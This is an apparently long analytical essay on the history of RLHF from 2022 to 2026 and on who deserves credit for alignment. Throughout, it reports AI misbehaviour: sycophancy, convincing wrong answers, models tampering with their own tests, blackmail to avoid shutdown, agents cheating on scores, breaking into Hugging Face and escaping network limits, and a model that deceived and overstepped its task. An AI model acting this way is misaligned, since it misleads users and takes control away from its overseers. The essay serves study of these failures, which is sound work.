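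It is hard to establish how much of that preference data still comes from people. Lambert says leading research is often hidden inside large technology companies, and outsiders cannot tell a reward model trained on AI judgements from one trained on human judgements. There is good evidence that leading chatbots still normally go through preference training in 2026, but not that most of the data comes from human comparisons.

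### Dividing the credit

Pretraining deserves most of the credit for what models know. LIMA, the token comparisons and Llama 2 70B's performance with three examples all support this. Supervised fine-tuning or a good prompt is enough to make a strong base model answer a question instead of continuing a list, so RLHF was not the only way to fix GPT-3's reply to the Moon landing request.

The InstructGPT results allow a rough estimate of how much RLHF improved the quality of answers. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a win rate into a distance between two models. OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, a distance of 1.7. They preferred it to GPT-3 with a good prompt 71% of the time (0.9) and to the supervised model 73% of the time (1.0). Either prompting or supervised fine-tuning alone therefore closed a little under half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT,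 and preference training closed the rest.

That share would be too generous as a general estimate. It assumes that the win rates fit on a single scale, and it comes from OpenAI's labellers judging requests to the company's own product. In the test by Rafailov and colleagues, PPO's distance from the starting model was only about 0.3. Base models have also improved since GPT-3, which leaves less for any later stage to add on ordinary requests.

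Preference training probably matters more for a model's worst answers, including its answers to people trying to make it do harm. LIMA's thousand examples left this problem largely unsolved, and both Meta and Anthropic got safer models by going beyond imitation. Three examples in a prompt did almost as well for Llama 2 70B, but that test used a fixed list of 200 requests and had no attacker who could read the reply and try again. None of these experiments gave imitation the same budget as RLHF and then exposed both models to determined attackers, so how much RLHF adds here remains unknown.

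Little of this credit now belongs to the exact method of 2022, which combined human comparisons, a separate reward model and PPO. Academics replaced PPO, Anthropic's safety researchers replaced many of the human judgements, and much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding comes from rewards that don't involve preferences. RLHF's practice of training a model on judgements of its own answers has lasted, and most leading chatbots still go through some form of it.

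## Where human feedback failed and who repaired it, 2022–2026

Skeptics expect developers to fix alignment problems as they arise. RLHF offers a way to check this, because researchers described its faults early. In mid-2023 Casper and colleagues listed 23 of them. They called 13 tractable, meaning better practice within RLHF could deal with them, and 10 fundamental, meaning a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF. The tractable problems included careless labellers and users who trick a model into misbehaving. The fundamental ones included people's inability to judge difficult work and how easily a model can mislead them.

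Some of the fundamental problems come from the form of the feedback. Suppose labellers always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and value it at 0. A then wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour A, even though labellers value B at 4 on average.

Casper and colleagues, most of them at universities, wrote that companies' research and product teams already knew about many of these faults. But Casper and colleagues could not say how much RLHF was to blame for some of them, such as models' tendency to flatter their users.

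### The over-optimization curve

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries got worse when a model was trained too hard against its reward model. Researchers call this over-optimization, and measuring it precisely takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were really improving.

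For reinforcement learning, the results fitted this formula:

R(*d*) = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

R is the quality of the answers as the large model scores them, starting from 0. The distance *d* is the square root of the language model's KL divergence from its starting point. A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β makes the small reward model's errors do more damage. With invented values of 0.9 for α and 0.3 for β, quality changes like this:

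| Distance *d* | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality R | 0.90 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 0.03 | −1.64 |

Quality peaks where log *d* equals α/β − 1, which is 2 here, so *d* is about 7.4. For any α and β, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. But the small reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who watched only that score would think the model was steadily improving.

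Larger reward models made β smaller. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

They also calculated how much fresh feedback should help. If developers split the training into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × *d* × log *k*. At a distance of 7.4 in the invented example, using two rounds instead of one would raise quality from 2.2 to 3.8. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which nobody had checked. Anthropic's weekly retraining was already a version of this approach.

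Bengio had predicted this kind of breakdown in 2019, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces the general worry to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Researchers concerned with alignment measured the breakdown. Any competent machine-learning engineer would try most of the remedies (more data, bigger reward models, fresh labels, stopping in time). They limit the problem but don't remove it. Dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't remove it either, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same shape fits such methods.

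### Telling users what they want to hear

In Gao's experiment, the large reward model's choices were correct by definition, but human labellers can choose an answer because it looks good or agrees with them. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned in 2021 that training on human approval could produce models that please their evaluators with flawed answers, which researchers call sycophancy. Christiano had made a similar point about his own scheme in 2015.

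*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2 had the largest drop.

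The researchers, all at Anthropic, then examined their own company's training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which scored a persuasive endorsement of a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

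Human feedback was only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and using the reward model to pick answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so, including some that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

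The best-known case is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. In early May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

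OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published one, with code, eighteen months earlier. OpenAI promised to add such tests. The episode only partly supports the skeptics' claim. Customers noticed the problem, and the company acted at once. But an ordinary product measure had helped to cause the failure, the ordinary release process had missed it, and alignment researchers had already built the remedy that OpenAI later adopted.

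Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that researchers measure sycophancy without asking people how they perceive the answers. The objection is reasonable for the benchmarks, since deferring to a user who may know better is sometimes right. It applies less to GPT-4o, whose users complained without being asked.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

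Flattery is easy to spot if you look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing, which is harder to detect. Casper and colleagues had listed this among the fundamental problems with RLHF a year earlier.

The team, from several universities and Anthropic, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of this particular task and one on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers in three minutes each and ten students to judge programs in ten minutes each. The judges earned more when they were right. All percentages in this table are from before and after the RLHF stage:

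| Task and reward | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. On the question-answering task, judges accepted about eight of every 20 wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward model and 13 after. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The programming model had learned to write less readable code that passed the judges' simple tests but still contained errors.

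The result is more worrying than experiments in which researchers train a model to deceive, because nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. A detection method that was almost perfect on a sabotaged model did no better than chance on these models.

These results may not generalise far, because the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had little time. The programming reward also only imitated human judgement, by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests. With more time, or a tool that pointed out likely errors, the judges might have done much better. Wen and colleagues called for more research on helping human evaluators.

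This failure has no general fix. Checkable rewards avoid it where a program can verify the whole answer, although models also learn to pass incomplete tests without solving the problem. The failure is hard for a product team to notice because user approval, the usual sign of success, goes up.

### Leike's evidence from Anthropic's agents

By 2025 developers were training models with far more reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks the models carried out as agents. Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, recalled in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that this shift had made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the tests for its own code, OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive, and most of the early models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

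He then reported a rapid improvement. Anthropic measures misbehaviour mainly with automated audits, in which one AI model puts another in a tempting situation and a third judges how the second behaves. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time.

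Anthropic's remedy for harmful behaviour by agents, such as the blackmail, was surprisingly simple. The company made examples for supervised learning, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike wrote that from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the problem fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there, and he credited a colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work. These materials match the three stages of InstructGPT, so a descendant of RLHF helped to repair behaviour that other training had produced or left in place.

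This is a company's account of its own products, and Leike called the audits very imperfect. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed training data that encouraged Opus 4.5 to recognise tests. The model then recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike concluded that recognising tests explained only a small part of the improvement.

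He also described the problems that remained. Researchers can still read and understand what current models do, which he called working "on easy mode". Anthropic had spent much of 2025 working on oversight of tasks that are hard to judge and had made little progress. He also pointed out that if simple data can make a model behave well, it can also make one malicious.

### Automated alignment researchers

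If the repairs are this simple, they may not need alignment researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find such repairs. Wen also led the experiment on misleading answers. The researchers chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with harmful requests, and assigned teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

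The score is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

closed share = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% on a test has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

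On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still suggests that much of this work is now cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 for a researcher.

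A problem that is "significantly reduced" can also be far from solved. When Chen and colleagues tested parts of their set-up on sycophancy, the full version closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset had some 2,400 examples, a tiny fraction of what Meta had collected for Llama 2, and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

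The agents relied heavily on methods people had already published. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper, and for power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitors caught these cases, though Chen and colleagues noted that the agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

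All of this applies to failures that somebody has already identified and learned to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research also involves many judgements that are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors in those judgements that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no model is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then believe a model was safe when it was not. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, is a co-author of the paper. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between measurable failures and judgements that are hard to check, and chose their ten failures partly because they could use benchmarks to determine whether a repair had worked.

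### The model that OpenAI shelved

Events later in 2026 gave less reason for optimism. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI model accessed an Australian health database. In September OpenAI paused tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable systems after an agent got past its network restrictions.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Engadget's *OpenAI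 reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

One improvement was that the model gave up on tasks less often. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This is a version of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that the InstructGPT and Anthropic teams faced in 2022, except that the model now acts on other people's systems.

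Leike's figures came from a different company, different models and different tests, so the Astra case does not contradict them. But it is evidence against the idea that developers had learned to keep such behaviour down reliably. OpenAI had the money, the staff and a strong commercial reason to fix the model before October, yet chose not to release it. Testing did catch the faults before release, which is much better than withdrawing a model afterwards, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had yet to identify the cause of Astra's faults, so it is unknown whether human feedback played a part.

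### Who did the repairs

| Failure | Predicted by | Measured by | Repair | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | Bengio, 2019, and others before him | Stiennon and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | Alignment and product teams, using fresh labels, larger reward models and early stopping | Under control but still present |
| Sycophancy | Christiano, 2015; Cotra, 2021 | Sharma and colleagues | OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update and promised release tests; others retrain models on corrective examples | Present in every open model with further training that Yao and colleagues tested |
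| Convincing wrong answers | Christiano, 2015; Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Wen and colleagues | Checkable rewards, for some tasks | No general repair |
| Agents that harm people to avoid shutdown | Russell, 2019 | Anthropic's alignment researchers, among others | Anthropic's alignment researchers | Close to zero in Anthropic's own tests |
| Agents that exceed their task and misreport it | Taylor and colleagues, 2016, in general terms | OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI plans further reinforcement learning | Unrepaired when OpenAI shelved Astra |

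In their 2023 catalogue of problems with RLHF, Casper and colleagues called sycophancy tractable, but it persists after three years of attention. They also warned that because developers used human approval both to train and to test models, the training and the tests would fail together. Testing has changed the most since then, because companies now run automated audits and other tests that do not depend on whether users like the answer. OpenAI lacked such a test for sycophancy in the GPT-4o case, but in the Astra case its tests found the problem before customers did.

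Dedicated alignment teams made most of the successful repairs through ordinary engineering, largely by using better data, using more data and knowing when to stop training. But people who worried about AI risk had usually predicted the failure and built the test for it, and at Anthropic they also made the training data. Skeptics can reply that this work is normal development, because companies now employ these teams as a normal part of making a product. That is true of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, though both companies acquired their teams because some of their founders and early staff worried about AI risk.

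The clearest success of pure product engineering was the withdrawal of GPT-4o, whose failure was obvious to millions of users. Product engineers alone would have had much less reason to look for convincing errors that users approve of, or for blackmail that appears only in invented scenarios. Chen and colleagues' results may widen this difference. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods that improve the scores. If work is divided this way, the part most like ordinary engineering will be the easiest to automate, and alignment researchers will spend more of their time deciding which failures to look for.

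## What each side takes the success of RLHF to show, 2022–2026

Most people in the dispute over credit accept roughly the same history of RLHF, but they draw opposite conclusions from it and usually leave some premises unstated. Written out in full, the skeptics' argument is:

1. Chatbots behave well because of RLHF.
2. RLHF is ordinary machine learning.
3. Companies would have done this machine learning even if nobody had worried about AI risk.
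4. Future alignment problems will resemble the ones that RLHF fixed.
5. Therefore a dedicated alignment field was unnecessary, and still is.

The argument for the field is:

1. Alignment researchers built RLHF.
2. RLHF made language models useful and safe enough for the public.
3. Without those researchers, others would have built it much later, or built something worse.
4. RLHF solved part of the problem that the field exists to solve.
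5. Therefore the field was necessary.

Skeptics often argue only that RLHF works and is ordinary machine learning, while defenders of alignment research often point only to who built it. Neither argument is enough to settle who deserves the credit. Fire doors are ordinary carpentry, but builders might not have fitted them in hospitals if nobody had worried about fires. RLHF could likewise be ordinary machine learning that depended on people worried about alignment. Those people could also have built something that others were about to build anyway.

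Both arguments depend on how replaceable the alignment researchers were. If large-scale RLHF would have arrived one or two years later without them, with a cruder assistant in the meantime, then calling their work either "unnecessary" or "necessary" is too strong. A fairer description is that they sped up RLHF's arrival and influenced its form. The remaining premises are harder to judge, and people who agree about the past often disagree about them.

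### Why alignment research looks like ordinary machine learning

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has supported the premise that RLHF is ordinary machine learning. In January 2023 he complained that people treat capability and alignment as unrelated, with bad researchers working on one and good researchers on the other. He thought the two were "almost the same thing" and expected deep learning to solve the problems of both (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). That March, he said RLHF may not even be mostly an alignment technique, because it makes a model more usable, and that making GPT-4 safer "looks very similar to all the other work" of building useful models (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*).

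Altman had an interest in this view, since his company gains if safety and usefulness coincide. But unlike the skeptics, he called AGI safety "worthy of study as its own category" in the January interview, because the stakes are high and some mistakes are irreversible. In March he said that nobody had yet found a way to align a very powerful system.

The resemblance to ordinary machine learning was intended. In 2016 Christiano proposed a programme called prosaic AI alignment. He thought developers might reach AGI by scaling up known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so alignment researchers should work out how to align systems built with those techniques. Its followers train neural networks on data and run experiments, as other machine-learning researchers do.

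Skeptics are right that RLHF is normal machine learning, but the alignment researchers who developed it expected their successes to look ordinary. The skeptics' point therefore counts only against people who thought that alignment would require a new kind of mathematics or a new design for AI.

Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still works this way. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 and released the following June, he said that researchers look at what is going wrong, forecast what will go wrong over perhaps the next year, and do fairly normal machine-learning research to fix it. He said this looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research".

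The job has also become more like product engineering. Google's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed, languages and following instructions, and a change made for safety can make it worse at any of the others. Shah's team therefore increasingly needs people who can add an obvious safeguard to the product rather than people who want to find the ideal one. He pointed out that DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since before he joined, although it did not have to. So the work uses ordinary engineering methods, but a company without special concern about AI risk might not have paid for all of it.

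The overlap also depends on what people mean by alignment. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, and the programmer intends the program to win, then a program that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned. A commenter preferred a strict definition, which covers only methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people. RLHF is a great success under the broad definition, but nobody yet knows whether it counts as an alignment method under the strict one.

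Others think the overlap has done harm. *What just happened?* describes a "gradual erosion of the boundary between alignment and capabilities research" and attributes it partly to the field's reluctance to criticise powerful people. It becomes easier to present a profitable project as a safety project as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

### Whether safety scores only track capability

One way to test Altman's claim is to check whether more capable models automatically do better on safety tests. Richard Ren and colleagues did this in 2024 in *Safetywashing*, a study of dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on standard tests of ability into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed:

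correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose a safety test ranks five models in the same order as their capability scores, except that the third and fourth are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could raise its score on this test just by building a more capable model. If the test instead ranks the models third, first, fifth, second and fourth, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is only 0.3, so greater capability would help much less.

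Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests correlate strongly with capability, including the test of common misconceptions on which InstructGPT and Llama 2 had improved and ratings of how much people like a chatbot's answers. Tests of social bias showed little relation to capability. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

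These results support Altman for some kinds of safety and contradict him for others. Skeptics can reasonably expect ordinary development to keep raising the safety scores that rise with capability. Improving the other scores takes deliberate work, though a product team might do this as well as an alignment team.

Companies that build the most capable chatbots also tend to spend the most on RLHF and other safety training, so either capability or training could explain why more capable chatbots score better. The InstructGPT experiment better separated the effects of model size and RLHF. It found that RLHF improved the answers far more than size did, even though people usually prefer answers from more capable models.

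### How much good behaviour comes from pretraining

Some optimists doubt that RLHF deserves much credit for chatbots' good behaviour. One is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He explains why in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, posted under the name agarriga, where he argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining and that further training quickly pushes them towards the good.

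This would remove the old worry that an AI would have no way to learn what people value. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could not teach it human values. But a language model learns from text in which people praise kindness, explain their promises and condemn cruelty. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei as agreeing that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

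Much of Garriga-Alonso's case comes from experiments that other people find alarming. In one, a language model acting as a trader in a simulation received a tip about a merger while its managers pressed it for profits. It bought the shares illegally and then covered this up. But instructions that strongly discouraged such conduct reduced its frequency to almost 0%, and instructions that encouraged it raised the frequency to almost 100%. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been trying to guess what its managers wanted.

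He also cites a 2025 study by Cundy and Gleave, who trained simple detectors to recognise lying from a model's internal activity. When they used the detectors' output as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He had expected this to be much harder. More generally, he says researchers can read much of what models write while reasoning and have never seen a model plan to take over the world.

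Lin and colleagues got safe answers from a Llama 2 base model with only three sample exchanges. This supports the view that the model learned ethics in pretraining, because a prompt that short cannot teach it. But pretraining text also describes many cruel and dishonest people, and simple data can bring out malice too, as Leike warned. Pretraining seems to supply many possible characters, and later training makes one of them the usual one. That later training may take little effort, but somebody still has to choose the character and check that it lasts.

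Greater capability alone does not seem to make models more resistant to attack. Garriga-Alonso cites work by FAR.AI on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Larger models were not consistently harder to trick unless they had received explicit safety training, though they needed fewer examples to learn from it. He expected more capable models to do better and fairly called the result "basically a wash".

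If Garriga-Alonso is right about pretraining, both arguments about credit are weaker. Skeptics would have a better reason for optimism than the success of RLHF. Alignment researchers could claim less credit for good behaviour, because they would mostly have brought out something already there. He does not think that companies could dismiss their alignment teams. He has credited Anthropic's researchers with much of the progress, and expects things to go badly if they all stop. He claims that the present effort is enough and that other people should work on something else.

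He also wrote that models just get better at following their developers' intentions as companies apply more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, which is evidence against his claim.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Narayanan and colleagues make a more limited case for treating RLHF as product engineering, calling it "essential to the commercial success of chatbots". They compare it with content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little harm. RLHF is better than most moderation because a model can recognise harmful requests that nobody listed in advance.

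They think RLHF is nearly useless against a determined attacker, because a criminal with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety training from an open model, and a government can train its own model. They conclude that defenders should protect the likely targets, such as software and social networks. *AI safety is not a model property*, a companion essay in AI as Normal Technology, argues more generally that safety requires looking at much more than models.

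Narayanan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems that act against people without human direction. They see no reason to think such a system would ever be more capable than people who use AI to do harm. They argue that society must prepare for those people anyway and that alignment will not stop them, so they consider it "moot" whether alignment would stop a rogue system.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for this last step. The agents came from one of OpenAI's own tests, and nobody with criminal intentions directed them. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped, as Narayanan and colleagues would expect. But better-aligned agents would not have attacked, so whether a company can align its own agents still matters. Their essay allows for this, since it predicts that alignment will matter more as AI systems gain autonomy.

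They therefore accept much of the skeptics' account of the past but not the premise that future problems will resemble past ones. But unlike defenders of the alignment field, they would put much of the effort into defences outside the model.

### Whether RLHF addressed the problem that worried people

In an online argument about OpenAI in 2022, a critic from within the alignment field said that RLHF did not even attempt to solve any problem that could kill everyone. He called it capabilities work that makes alignment harder, because it rewards any behaviour that hides a fault from the raters. He had also accused the researchers of paying lip service to safety. He kept his technical objection but withdrew that accusation after learning that the WebGPT team had discussed the risks with Christiano and would probably have stopped if the arguments against the work had been stronger.

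His reasoning threatens the field's argument more than the skeptics'. He argued that RLHF lowers the risk of extinction only if it helps in a future where people would otherwise have died. It suits futures in which faults show up and engineers correct them one at a time, but people would probably survive those anyway because they are good at trial and error. In most of the dangerous futures, he thought, nobody can see the fault, and RLHF makes things worse by removing the visible failures that might have served as a warning.

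This leaves out the cases in between. Suppose ordinary trial and error is enough in 70% of possible futures, nothing works in 10%, and in the remaining 20% the outcome depends on how well researchers understand the dangers before AI becomes powerful. Early work on RLHF could save lives only in that 20%, and Christiano's reasons for starting early apply to those futures. Because RLHF existed, researchers could study its failures while models were still too weak to do much damage. They measured over-optimization and showed that models learn to write convincing wrong answers. The value of this early work depends on how likely the middle group of futures is, which nobody knows.

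Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made a related case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training selects for behaviour and leaves a system with whatever drives happened to produce that behaviour. Evolution, for example, favoured people who liked energy-rich food. That taste led people to the energy they needed until they invented alternatives such as sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a chatbot's politeness may fit its training without showing what the chatbot would do with much more power. If they are right, good behaviour today would be weak evidence of how a more powerful system would behave, but their theory is also hard to test before systems become dangerous.

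In 2019 alignment researchers, Shah among them, were still writing about household robots that might break a vase because nobody had told them not to. Language models now understand many such unstated wishes. Some researchers reply that understanding them was never the hard part of alignment, which some critics see as moving the goalposts.

The complaint is fair to some people and unfair to others. RLHF was progress by the standard of MIRI's own 2016 list of obstacles. Christiano's 2015 warnings, however, were about systems that people cannot reliably judge, and he still worries about such systems.

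### Checking systems that people cannot follow

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, calls most of today's models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average person would reach after full reflection, he would probably choose Claude's. He is still very worried about later models.

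RLHF and the repairs that followed it depend on people's ability to recognise bad answers. A reviewer finds a fault in what the model did, and the developers train it away. A system much more intelligent than its reviewers may act in ways too complicated for them to understand, leaving them without reliable examples to correct it with. Hubinger thought developers had not yet really faced this problem, because people could still review what models did, sometimes with help from another model.

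He also wants models to behave well for the right reasons, so that they go on doing so where nobody can check. In early 2024 he gave three ways in which this might fail, with the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Possible cause | Chance in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a model with harmful goals | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
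| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world produces a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | Hardly tested, and still the most worrying |

If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been about 32% to 43% in 2024. Using the lower figure for pretraining and keeping the others reduces it only to about 29% to 39%. Garriga-Alonso's best evidence concerns what models learn in pretraining, the cause that worried Hubinger least. It is also relevant to the second cause, but much less so to agents that developers train for months-long tasks such as running a business.

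Garriga-Alonso proposes to address the oversight problem by having each aligned model help supervise a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger agrees that this is the main plan. But the first supervisor has to be aligned already, and a misaligned one could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself. Unless people could detect and correct failures between handovers, ten in a row would succeed about 90% of the time if each had a 99% chance of preserving good values, and only about 60% of the time if each had a 95% chance. In late 2025 Anthropic still relied heavily on people reviewing its models' behaviour.

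Hubinger uses Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an unsolved question in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults they can detect, alignment is at most as hard as the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks the evidence has not ruled out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme.

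Even the steam engine does not fit the skeptics' case well. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates, with help from an AI model, that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work over about two centuries, including 10,000 to 20,000 by boiler inspectors. These numbers are very rough, but inspection was a separate job from building engines. A technology can therefore need dedicated safety workers even if its problems are ordinary and nobody fears extinction.

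Shah is much more optimistic than Hubinger. In 2019 he put the chance of avoiding extinction from adversarial AI at about 90%, even without further work by longtermists. In the later interview, published by 80,000 Hours, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He said developers might accidentally reward deception, but they would be training models on tasks that last a week or a month at most. The natural prediction, in his view, is that a model would cheat to get a high score within that time, while taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. He also expected to see many of the problems early enough to work on them.

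Wiblin asked Shah whether the good behaviour of present models had contributed to his optimism, and Shah answered "not particularly". He had become worried because people might be unable to follow the reasoning of superhuman systems, a problem today's systems do not pose. Their success, he said, "isn't really that much evidence" about how developers will cope with it. Skeptics can thus cite Shah's view that things will probably turn out well, but not to argue that RLHF shows this. He also thinks the risk justifies a significant amount of work, and does such work for that reason.

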